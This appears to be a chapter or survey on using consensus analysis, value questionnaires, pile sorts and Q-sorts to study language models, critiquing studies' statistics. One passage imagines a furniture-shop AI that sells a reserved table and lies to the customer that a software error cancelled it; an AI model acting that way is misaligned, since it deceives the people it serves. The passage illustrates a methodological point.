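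Other researchers look for several answer keys. Gatewood (2012), in *Cultural Models, Consensus Analysis, and the Social Organization of Knowledge*, points out that the second factor can reveal differences between subcultures, so it is worth examining even when the ratio is high. Lacy, Snodgrass and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Method for Detecting and Describing Cultural Complexity*, developed techniques for finding two or more subgroups, whether or not the researcher already knows about them.

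Gürkan and Suchow's approach also estimates the number of keys. Each respondent is more likely to belong to a large group than a small one, but can start a new group if none fits. They used it to analyze 2,105 American adults' answers to 62 questions in their survey on responsible AI, and found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members.

One of the four groups was consistently more positive about AI than the others, and another was consistently more negative. These may be differences in belief or in how people use a rating scale. If one group's key is the same as another's plus a constant, a single key fits the answers equally well as long as the members of one group have a higher *b*. Researchers can't distinguish these two explanations from the data alone, so the result depends on what they assume about response bias. Differences in how groups rank the items are much better evidence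 of separate keys.

### Agreement from other causes

Aunger's main objection is that agreement is a poor sign of culture, which he defines as what people learn from one another. He recounts a study in which Boster and Weller asked Americans to classify foods as "hot" or "cold" in the sense of humoral medicine. Americans have no such system, but they agreed with one another as much as people in a group that does have one. They had apparently used what they knew about spicy food and which dishes people serve warm.

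People can also share a tradition without agreeing much about it. The Guatemalan informants didn't agree on the details of hot and cold medicines, but people who believe in them almost certainly learned about them from others, since hardly anyone would invent such a system alone.

Aunger also tested how stable the results are, using interviews about food avoidances with 450 people in the Ituri Forest, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. He removed the youngest informants, drew random samples, selected different questions and changed how answers were coded. The estimated key changed considerably. Random samples from a single ethnic group differed almost as much as samples from different ethnic groups.

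Aunger acknowledges that some of these changes, such as recoding answers as missing, go beyond normal practice. But any fieldworker could end up with a different random sample or fewer young people. The sample sizes that Romney and colleagues recommend don't protect against this, because they are calculated for informants who all share one key. Recalculating the key for many resampled groups of informants, as with the salience scores from free lists, would show which answers are stable.

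Defenders of the method can reply that it was never meant to show where beliefs come from. Gatewood describes it as a way to study how much knowledge people share and how that knowledge is distributed among them. Boster goes further and would call agreement shared culture even if people reached it independently. In a passage that Aunger quotes, Boster calls it ironic that the consensus model may work best in such cases. People who work out the answers for themselves satisfy the independence assumption better than people who learned them from the same teacher.

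Romney and colleagues didn't treat a high ratio as sufficient either. They said their trivia questions don't deal with a cultural pattern, even though the students' answers easily passed the test. This is a reasonable defense of the arithmetic, but it means the arithmetic alone can't identify a cultural domain. The researcher also needs other evidence that the questions belong together and that the informants learned the answers from their community.

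As the American food study suggests, one way to get such evidence is to put the same questions to outsiders who never had a chance to learn the local answers. If the outsiders produce the same answer key, general knowledge or common sense is enough to explain the agreement. If they agree on a different key, or don't agree at all, the insiders' consensus is more likely to reflect something the insiders learned from one another.

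## Consensus analysis when the informants are models

The arithmetic of consensus analysis works with models too, but what agreement means depends on what the researcher counts as one informant.

| One informant is | What high agreement shows | What the informants share |
|---|---|---|
| A resampled answer | The model answers consistently | Everything except the random draws |
| A prompt wording | The phrasing makes little difference | The model |
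| A persona | The personas' views are alike, or the descriptions have little effect | The model and most of the prompt |
| A language | The model gives the same answers in each language | The model, but only some of the relevant training text |
| A separate model | The models have learned similar answers | Much of their training data, and sometimes a common ancestor |

### Samples from one model

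Repeated samples come closest to satisfying the independence assumption, but they make the test almost impossible to fail. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer to every yes-no question 90% of the time. Two samples then match on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of the questions. The corrected agreement is 0.64, so each sample gets a competence of 0.8. This number only measures how consistent the model is, and it rises to 1 as the temperature approaches 0. Every pair of samples has the same expected agreement, so one factor accounts for all the agreement apart from noise. With enough questions, any model that doesn't answer at random will have a high eigenvalue ratio.

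Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether samples are independent. Several small models answered the same benchmark questions 30 to 100 times, and Ali looked for groups of questions that a model tended to get right on the same passes. When every answer had its own random seed, the number that starts the random draws, none of 12 runs showed such a group. Groups appeared when all questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. With a shared seed, for instance, a draw that favors the letter "B" can favor it in many questions at once. Ali's test could have missed a small group, but using a new seed for every answer is an easy way to avoid the problem.

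Treating samples as informants can also make a result look more certain than it is. In *Assessing Common Ground through Language-based Cultural Consensus* (2024), Domanski, Rudinger and colleagues asked 64 adults, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to judge which speakers had similar knowledge. The researchers borrowed the idea that agreement reveals shared knowledge, but used anchored triads instead of estimating an answer key. For each of 42 questions, the judge read what a sports expert and a novice had said about sports and decided which of them a third speaker resembled more.

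GPT-4 was right 58% of the time, people 54%, and GPT-3.5 50%, which is chance level. GPT-4's result was statistically significant over repeated runs. But 58% of 42 questions is about 24 correct answers, and guessing at random would get at least that many about 22% of the time. More runs on the same transcripts can't show whether GPT-4 would also do well on other transcripts. The paper is also inconsistent about expertise. According to its abstract, people and GPT-4 did better with experts, but according to its results section, GPT-4 did better with novices and people did equally well with both.

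### Wordings, personas and languages

When each prompt wording counts as an informant, the number of informants means little, because a researcher can write as many wordings as they like. Low agreement is also ambiguous. *Repertoires, Not Scores* argues that culturally competent people express different values in different contexts, so a model whose answers change may be adapting well or just be sensitive to the prompt. It proposes comparing how much the answers shift between meaningfully different situations with how much they shift between trivial rewordings. In consensus analysis, a researcher could apply this by using only paraphrases as informants and treating different situations as different questions.

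Personas seem more like separate people, so their agreement can look like a shared culture. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) built four personas for each of 20 countries: a young, a middle-aged and an older person, and one representing the whole population. Each persona was a paragraph of instructions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs and values. The researchers gave all four personas to the same model and asked it to decide 310 dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash.

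The median eigenvalue ratio was 23.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and 22.2 for Qwen2.5-14B, and all 20 panels passed the 3-to-1 rule with both models. Dao-Sy and colleagues conclude that the personas in each panel share one consensus.

However, four near-copies of one informant would also produce ratios like these. The American personas differ only in age and in two of ten descriptions, national pride and views on contested moral issues. With the smaller model, two personas from the same country chose the same side in an average of 95% of the dilemmas. If every pair matched exactly that often, the corrected agreement would be 0.90. In a matrix with ones on the diagonal, the first two eigenvalues would be 3.71 and 0.10, a ratio of about 39.

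The country descriptions also had little effect. Dao-Sy and colleagues measured how far the final decisions were from the preferences of real people in each country. For the smaller model, the average distance was 0.356 with the correct country's profile, 0.357 with a randomly chosen profile from another country, and 0.359 with the most different profile available. The differences were larger for the 14B model (0.395, 0.412 and 0.416). But with either model, the correct profile did better than a wrong one in only 10 to 12 of the 20 countries.

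So a high ratio can come from the personas sharing one model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, even when each row is supposed to represent a different person. Some of the agreement may be realistic, since real people probably agree on many of these dilemmas too, such as whether to save a human or an animal. A useful control would be a panel with one persona from each of four very different countries. If its ratio is also above 20, the ratio isn't evidence of a national culture.

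Near-copies also distort the weights that consensus analysis assigns to informants according to their estimated reliability. When Dao-Sy and colleagues weighted personas this way, the weights often collapsed onto a single persona.

A model's answers are more likely to vary between languages, because the Japanese and French texts it learned from, for example, describe food differently. *MAKIEval* (2025) measures how much the cultural items a model mentions overlap between prompt languages. It calls this overlap "cultural consensus", though the measure is simpler than the one anthropologists use. The overlap was only about 0.2 for the three larger models. ChatGPT's answers about food overlapped more between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean. This looks more like several regional answer keys than a single one. But two open-ended answers in the same language can also name different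 dishes, so the overlap between repeated samples in one language would be a useful baseline.

### Separate models with the same mistakes

Separate models are the closest equivalent to separate people, but they learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's output. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies.

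The overlap can be even larger in specialized subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. If *k* models have errors with an average correlation of *φ*, the number is

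*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2, independent voters. Rewording the prompt, reversing the labels or raising the temperature made almost no difference to this number, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.9.

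A panel of models with this correlation can't be worth more than 1/0.391, or 2.6, independent votes, however many models it includes. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on this and two similar datasets. This implies that people's errors are also correlated, but only at about 0.08 to 0.16, which puts the limit for a large crowd at 6 to 12 votes.

Nine knowledgeable informants can be enough under Romney and colleagues' assumptions. But on the 319 questions where Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they disagreed with the human majority 9% of the time. Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene method, a close relative of consensus analysis. It matched the human answers on 70.7% of the questions, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

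These results are a problem for anyone who wants to infer the facts, or people's views, from agreement among models, but less so for a researcher who wants to describe what models have in common, because a mistake that all models share is part of their answer key. Among Kohli's models, about half of the unanimous errors involved calling something a contradiction when most people didn't. The models may simply use the word more broadly than people do, which is the kind of shared convention that consensus analysis is meant to find. The pattern also doesn't seem to be specific to particular companies' models, since errors correlated at 0.39 between families and only slightly more, at 0.44, within them.

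Combining model families may therefore not make the informants much more independent. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to judge whether claims were true. The probes' errors correlated at 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Suppose two probes each accept a quarter of all false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 6% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 13%, and with 0.26, still 11%.

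Models' answers are not independent given the answer key if some models agree for reasons that don't apply to the rest. Ali had 24 models answer 500 multiple-choice questions and found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill came from preferences for certain letters. The pattern was much weaker without Llama-3.2-1B, a small model that answered "A" 81% of the time. After Ali corrected for letter preferences, much of the faint remaining structure seemed to come from near-duplicate models, such as Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini.

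A researcher can reduce these effects by rotating the answer options and keeping only one model from each group of close relatives. As a further check, Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking models about opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it's larger. Two models that accept both claims must share at least one error, which the researcher can detect without an answer key. In a survey, opposite statements would likewise reveal models that appear to share a view only because they agree with everything.

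Different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, but researchers disagree about how similar. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used an embedding to compare responses to 100 open-ended requests. Responses by different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always share a topic and often a format. In their tests, 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8.

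Neither group collected human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how alike people's answers would be. Still, when Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 models for 50 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Of the 12 topics they tried, time had some of the least varied responses.

### Sixty rows for each country

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used consensus analysis to compare models with people who had answered the World Values Survey. They chose ten countries and twelve domains, including religious values, economic values and trust. They call the five countries with little ethnic diversity single-culture (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands) and the five more diverse countries multi-culture (Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States).

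Ten models answered 146 survey questions for each country. The researchers used six prompt wordings, most of which asked how someone from that country would answer, and set the temperature to 0. This produced 60 rows of answers per country.

Pothugunta and Lalor correlated the answers of every pair of respondents and took each respondent's competence from the first factor. They then estimated the answer key as a competence-weighted average of the answers. They used the absolute value of each competence score, so a strongly negative score, which is a warning sign, counts as high competence.

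Pothugunta and Lalor first put people and models in the same matrix. People had the highest average competence in five domains, including happiness and migration, while models scored higher in some others. They caution that a higher score doesn't mean better cultural knowledge. A model that always gives a country's most typical answer will score higher than most people there, whose own opinions sometimes differ from that answer.

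They then analyzed people and models separately and compared the results with two measures. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two answer keys match after rounding to whole numbers. The difference in variance is the share of variance that the first factor explains among the models, minus the same share among people. It is positive if the models agree with one another more than people do.

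| Domain | Matching answers: multi-culture | Matching answers: single-culture | Difference in variance: multi-culture | Difference in variance: single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.228 | +0.121 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.202 | +0.150 |

These domains illustrate the three patterns that Pothugunta and Lalor describe. On corruption and religious values, the models' key mostly matches people's, but the models agree with one another too much, which the researchers call consensus inflation. On happiness in single-culture countries, the models agree with one another much less than people do and their key rarely matches people's, which is a consensus gap. On science and technology and on economic values, the models agree with one another but not with people, which is a heterogeneity gap.

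The researchers also repeated the analysis for each prompt and each model. Prompt wording affected the results somewhat, especially for single-culture countries, but the domain mattered more. Larger models' six rows generally agreed more closely, which here means only that rewording the prompt changed their answers less.

### Can sixty related rows stand for a population?

The people described their own views and experiences, while the models estimated how someone from the country would answer. If 60 demographers estimated the average height of Japanese men, their estimates would be far more alike than the heights of 60 Japanese men. So even very well-informed models should show "inflated" consensus. The comparison would be fairer if researchers asked people how most of their compatriots would answer, or had the models answer as particular survey respondents with a given age, education and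 income.

The 60 rows are also closely related, since each model supplies six rows and five of the ten models are versions of Qwen. Suppose the Qwen models all gave identical answers in every wording, and each of the other five models was consistent across wordings but uncorrelated with every other model. The first eigenvalue would be 30 and the second 6, so the ratio would be 5 and the first factor would explain 50% of the variance, even though half of the models share nothing with any other model.

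If different models correlate at 0.39, as in Kohli's study, and one model's responses to the six prompt wordings correlate at 0.9, Kohli's formula gives a rough estimate that the 60 rows contain as much information as about 2.3 independent informants. The real number could be quite different, because Kohli measured correlations between models' errors, whereas survey opinions have no correct answers. Adding a seventh prompt wording would hardly change that number.

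Another weakness is that the three domains in the table have only five questions each. A match of 0.88 therefore means 22 of 25 answers (five questions in five countries). Correlations between two people's answers to five questions are very noisy. Subtracting the average from five answers also leaves only four dimensions, so the first factor explains at least 25% of the variance even if everyone answers at random.

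Rounding makes the contrast between corruption and science look larger than it is. Two random answers match 25% of the time on the corruption questions, which have four answer options, and 10% of the time on the science questions, which use a scale from 1 to 10. Averages of 7.4 and 7.6 on the science questions round to 7 and 8, so they count as a mismatch although they are almost the same.

The −0.305 for happiness may depend heavily on how the analysis treats people who gave the same answer to all five questions, because a correlation can't be calculated for them. The five questions are about how often the respondent's family went without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. In rich countries such as Germany and Japan, many people presumably answered "never" every time. Happiness was also the only domain in which the difference in variance clearly differed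 between single-culture and multi-culture countries after Pothugunta and Lalor corrected for testing twelve domains.

The finding that models agree among themselves about science but differ from people may well be right. To test it, a researcher could take one row of answers from each of a few unrelated models, draw many random groups of the same number of people, and compare the models' agreement with each group's on a longer set of questions.

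### Countries as rows

*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (ICML 2026) uses countries as informants. A model answers the same question for each of 170 countries, so agreement measures how similar the countries are in that model's answers. The idea comes from Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), who argued in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that a model will always encounter cultures it knows little about, so it needs a general awareness of how cultures vary as well as facts about particular ones.

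*Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from the Abu Dhabi university MBZUAI, describes the study in more detail. The researchers tested eight models on nine domains, including food, religion, holidays and currency. They recorded the probability of each possible answer for every country and used these probabilities to build a matrix of similarities between countries. They then calculated the effective rank, which estimates how many distinct patterns the matrix contains, and the spectral gap ratio, which measures how strongly countries share a main pattern.

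An example with four countries shows why both the effective rank and the gap are useful. The effective rank here is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares, a common definition, and the gap is the first eigenvalue divided by the second.

| Similarity between countries | Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Gap | The study's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give the same answers | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | Infinite | House numbers |
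| Two blocs of two countries | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2.0 | 1 | Religion |
| Every pair has a similarity of 0.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 5 | Food |
| No similarity | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 1 | Currency |

House numbers and food both pass the 3 to 1 rule, but the effective rank shows that food also varies locally. Religion and currency both fail it, although countries form blocs on religion and have nothing in common on currency.

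For a human comparison, 80 people from 16 world regions ranked the nine domains by how much they expected answers to vary between countries. Newer models with instruction tuning matched the human rankings better than older ones, but larger models weren't consistently better; Llama-8B, for example, did better than the 70B version. According to MBZUAI, all eight models placed food beside currency, as if every country's cuisine were unique. The researchers think the models have learned national dishes as separate stereotypes and miss the ingredients and cooking styles that neighboring countries share.

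The human rankings support this only in part. People put convenience foods near the common end, but national dishes and currency near the country-specific end. They ranked the domains only by how much they vary, so the rankings can't show whether countries form clusters. MBZUAI also reports that GPT-2 always put countries in the "everyone's alike" category, which is hard to reconcile with all eight models making the same mistake about food.

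The method might also hide regional similarities. If it counts only identical answers as similar, it misses the connection between "plov" in one country and "pilaf" in another, which are closely related rice dishes. A model could encode this relationship and still appear to treat the two cuisines as unrelated.

The same mistake in several models isn't strong independent evidence about each of them. *The Culture Within* (2026) compares how a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model represent 75 countries in their hidden states. Countries that are close together in one model are usually close together in the others.

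Anchored triads would test a model's knowledge of cuisines more directly. A researcher could ask the model whether Uzbek food is more like Tajik or Norwegian food, and repeat this for many sets of countries. If the model consistently picks the neighbor, its answers reflect regional similarities that the question about national dishes failed to reveal.

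## Eliciting values: lists, Q-sorts and the arrangement of value concepts

A sorting task is harder to interpret with value words than with names of fish or cuisines, because values could guide the model's own behavior. If a model puts honesty next to loyalty, the result may reflect how it relates the two words, which values it associates with some group of people, or which values guide its behavior.

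Suppose a model handles customer service for a furniture shop. In a pile sort of virtues, it puts honesty with loyalty in 48 of 50 samples, and when asked about Japanese office workers, it ranks loyalty above honesty. A regular customer asks it to hold the last oak table until Friday, and it agrees. On Thursday it sells the table to someone else and tells the regular customer that a software error cancelled the reservation. The model has broken a promise and lied about it, so it has acted on neither value. Its pile sort was still sensible, but a con artist could have sorted the cards the same way.

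The values a model ascribes to a group are a separate matter. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with survey data on six cultural dimensions. The models' answers placed all the countries close together, near the middle of almost every dimension and far from their survey positions. This is evidence about the models' knowledge of those countries, but not about how the models would treat anyone.

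### Schwartz's circle

Most research on models' values relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten basic values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is next to self-direction. Neighboring values have compatible motives, and opposite ones conflict. For example, people who want novelty (stimulation) also tend to want independence (self-direction) and care less about conformity. A later version divides the circle into 19 narrower values.

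Researchers usually measure these values with the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Each item describes a person, such as someone who thinks it is important to care for those close to them, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person on a scale from 1 to 6. Researchers average the respondent's ratings for each value, then subtract the respondent's average across all items because some people give high ratings to everything.

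To test whether the values form a circle, researchers correlate every pair of values across respondents and apply multidimensional scaling. An idealized case shows why this can work. Suppose the ten values are 36 degrees apart on the circle. Each person has a favorite point on the circle and rates every value by the cosine of its angle from that point, and the favorite points are spread evenly. The correlation between two values is then the cosine of the angle between them: 0.81 for neighbors, −0.31 for values three places apart and −1 for opposites. Converting each correlation *r* to a distance of √(2(1 − *r*)) gives 0.62, 1.62 and 2, which are the straight-line distances between those values on a circle of radius 1.

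Real answers are much noisier, but people's values form a rough circle in the predicted order. The test could have failed, with the values forming a few clumps or a circle in a different order. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) stresses the importance of negative correlations, which put conflicting values on opposite sides.

The map here comes entirely from differences between respondents, since nobody compares two values as they would in a pile sort. The answers of one person, or of a model that answers the same way every time, therefore can't form a circle.

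### A population from one model

In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave a 57-item version of the questionnaire to six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They used five kinds of prompt and ran each 300 times at each of two temperatures. The basic prompt contained only the questionnaire's instructions. The other four also told the model to answer as someone with a particular name, as someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a persona the model had written earlier, or, in prompts they call value anchors, as a person with one particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

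They compared the resulting maps of 19 values with a map based on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The table shows the squared differences that remained after Procrustes comparison, for models run at a temperature of 0. Lower numbers mean a better match.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| Name | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
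| Persona written by the model | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Value anchor | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If both maps are scaled to the same size, as is usual in Procrustes comparison, 19 randomly scattered points would score about 0.92 on average. GPT-4's answers to the basic prompt therefore contained no recognizable circle. The models reproduced the order of importance more easily, and for many combinations of model and prompt, the ranking of the values correlated with the human one at above 0.8.

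Rozen and colleagues also found out why the anchors worked so well. When a model answered as someone with a particular value, it also rated neighboring values high, and its ratings fell roughly like a sine wave towards the opposite side of the circle. Ratings with this pattern produce the circle mathematically, much as in the idealized case above, except that here the researchers supplied the favorite points.

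The result shows that these models had learned which values tend to go together in people, which is impressive because the anchor mentioned only one value. It doesn't show that the models held any of the values, since a novelist can write 19 convincing characters with different priorities, and the characters' answers would form a circle too. Rozen and colleagues conclude that models can't be treated as individuals with a coherent set of value priorities.

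*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven models and ten values. The score was 1 minus the remaining difference, so higher is better. It averaged 0.79 to 0.83, depending on how the study mixed the value prompts into a population, while ten random points would score about 0.17. The best mix used the model without a value prompt to represent the 53% of people with no dominant value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) found a roughly similar arrangement in a model's hidden states.

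Yehudai and colleagues also tested whether the simulated people's values were related to behavior as they are in real people. The models' pattern of correlations matched the human pattern at 0.59 on average. However, the researchers measured behavior with more questionnaires, about things like helping others and donating to charity. A model can produce this pattern if it knows what kind of person gives money to an animal shelter.

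Another approach is to treat a model's varying answers as a population. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Do LLMs Have Values?*, 2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed the answers in the same ten-dimensional value space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. The models formed tight clusters at or beyond the edge of the human range. Eleven of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the people of any country. But as with repeated samples in consensus analysis, the spread of a model's answers only measures how inconsistent the model is, so there's no reason to expect it to match the differences between people in a country.

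Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a stable core of values, partly because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often repeated the same wrong answer when predicting which emoji belonged to a tweet. It's hard to see what this consistency has to do with values.

### Value words from models' own text

Schwartz's values are an etic starting point for studying models, because a psychologist chose them to describe people. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, tried to derive a set of values from text that models had written. Their procedure resembles free listing followed by grouping, but each step works differently:

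| Step | Free listing and pile sorting | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Collect items | Informants name values | One model extracts value-laden statements from existing text, and another names the values behind them |
| Choose items | Keep those that many informants name | Merge near-duplicates, keeping the more frequent word |
| Measure similarity | Informants sort the words | Correlate how strongly 693 subjects support each value |
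| Find groups | Clustering or scaling | Principal component analysis |

Each of the 693 subjects was one of 33 models paired with one of 21 prompts. Another model read their responses and judged how far each subject supported or opposed each value. The study then used principal component analysis to look for a few weighted sums of these judgments, or factors, that captured most of the differences between subjects.

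This produced five factors. Social responsibility includes equity, empathy and teamwork. Risk-taking includes boldness and adventure, with stability at its negative end. The others are rule-following (order, prudence), self-competence (confidence, achievement) and rationality (objectivity, logic). All five passed a standard test of whether the values within each factor go together, but Ye and colleagues had already removed some values to make the factors clear and reliable.

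Unlike in free listing, the subjects didn't choose the words. If a model writes that everyone should have a say before a decision, the naming model might call this "democracy", "equality" or "teamwork", and the choice affects the final list. The procedure also doesn't use the order in which values appear, so it can't measure salience the way Smith's index does.

The grouping step also has a different meaning. Equity and empathy share a factor because models that support one tend to support the other. In a pile sort, the same models might put equity with democracy and empathy with kindness. Both results could be right, since the factor shows which values occur together and the pile sort shows which words are similar in meaning.

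A more serious problem is that the differences between subjects may have come from the prompts. Ye and colleagues took the idea of value-anchoring prompts from Rozen and colleagues, who based their anchors on Schwartz's theory. If the prompts caused most of the variation, the five factors partly reflect the human theory they were supposed to replace.

Ye and colleagues report that their factors describe models better than Schwartz's values do. On one index of fit, where 1 is perfect, their factors scored 0.68, compared with 0.56 for Schwartz's four broad groups and 0.23 for his ten values. But researchers usually want at least 0.90, so none of the three fits well. On another index, where lower is better, the new factors did slightly worse than Schwartz's values (0.12 against 0.10 and 0.11). The comparison also favored the new factors because the individual values came from Ye and colleagues'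 own list, and they used an embedding model to match each one to one of Schwartz's values.

The factors predicted which of two models was safer with 87% accuracy, compared with 81% and 74% for the two versions of Schwartz's system. These figures are uncertain by 9 to 16 percentage points. The researchers measured values in responses to prompts from the same benchmark that supplied the safety scores. Some of this accuracy is therefore unsurprising, since a model that refuses to explain how to pick a lock will look both safe and rule-following.

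An ordinary free list would be simpler. A researcher could use several hundred fresh prompts to ask a model what matters when someone is deciding whether to report a colleague or how to divide an inheritance. The researcher would count the values the model names, and other samples from the same model could then sort the most common ones. The list would be in the model's own words and would not depend on anyone's theory of values, though the choice of situations would still influence it.

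### Q-sorts

A Q-sort asks people to rank a set of statements by placing them in a grid with a fixed number of spaces in each column. To put a ninth statement in a column with eight spaces, a person has to move another one out. The researcher then correlates each person's ranking with everyone else's and uses factor analysis to find groups of people with similar rankings.

Suppose three people rank five statements from +2 (most important) to −2 (least important):

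| | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep promises | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Help strangers | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| Obey the rules | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Speak freely | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Be successful | −2 | −2 | −1 |

Everyone uses the same five scores, so the correlation between two people is the sum of the products of their scores divided by 10. It is 0.9 for Ida and Jon, 0.2 for Ida and Kim, and 0.1 for Jon and Kim. Factor analysis would therefore find one viewpoint shared by Ida and Jon and a second for Kim. Researchers can then take a weighted average of the sorts of people who share a viewpoint and put it back into the grid to get a typical sort for that viewpoint.

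The test of Schwartz's circle correlates values across people, whereas a Q-sort study correlates people across statements. Consensus analysis also compares people, but it is normally used to find a single answer key, while Q-sort researchers expect several viewpoints.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same 140 moral statements, written to cover all 19 of Schwartz's narrower values. The sorting grid had nine columns, with 28 spaces in the middle column and 8 in each end column. The 35 human participants lived in 22 countries, and their sorts produced three viewpoints. "Empathic Protection" was the main viewpoint of 22 people, "Civic Decency" of 8, and "Liberty & Accountability" of 5. Leaving out any one participant barely changed the viewpoints.

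Twelve models from four families each sorted the statements ten times at a temperature of 0 and ten times at 0.7, giving 240 sorts. Each model wrote a complete ranking of the 140 statements, and a program then divided it into the columns of the grid. Ranking 140 codes in one go is a rather different task from moving cards around a screen, though Zheng and colleagues call the method symmetric.

The researchers gave every statement three coordinates. For people, these were the statement's scores in the three viewpoints, and for a model, they came from a principal component analysis of its ten sorts. The researchers then compared the two sets of coordinates with a Procrustes correlation, and separately by correlating the distances between statements.

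At a temperature of 0, GPT-5.1 had the highest Procrustes correlation, at 0.372, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 0.371. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.065. The correlations between distances were lower, at most 0.176. A set of 140 random points in three dimensions would have a Procrustes correlation of roughly 0.1, so several models did no better than chance.

These figures probably reveal little about the models' values. The human map is based on differences between people's viewpoints, but a model's map is based on differences between its repeated answers to the same prompt. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which removes whatever the ten sorts have in common. If a model always ranks kindness first and power last, the analysis removes that preference and leaves only the random variation between sorts.

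The results fit this explanation. GPT-5.1's repeated sorts correlated with one another at only 0.47, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlated at 0.997. Across the nine models that have scores at a temperature of 0, those that sorted less consistently tended to match people more closely, with a correlation of −0.82 between consistency and match.

Two Qwen3 models and one Gemini model had no score at a temperature of 0 because their sorts were too similar. The Qwen3 models produced ten identical rankings even at a temperature of 0.7, which requires near certainty about every place in a list of 140 statements. They may have copied the order of the statements in the prompt. Shuffling the statements for each run, as with pile sorts, would show whether this happened.

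Zheng and colleagues also correlated each model's average sort with the human viewpoint it matched best, which is a better measure of whether the models and people have similar priorities. The median correlation was 0.14 and the maximum 0.33. These are low compared with the correlations above 0.8 that Rozen and colleagues found for rankings of 19 values, but those rankings averaged several items per value, which removes a lot of the noise that remains in a ranking of 140 separate statements.

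### Does forced sorting make the answers more stable?

Many researchers doubt that questionnaires measure anything stable in a model. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models a popular political test with 62 statements and no neutral option. When they didn't force the models to choose an answer, even the most compliant model gave no valid answer to about a quarter of the statements, and four models never gave one. Most of the invalid responses the researchers examined included a remark that an AI has no opinions.

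When Röttger and colleagues forced a choice, small changes in wording affected the answers. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten versions of the question. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

These models are old, but Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems in five newer ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number, the answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

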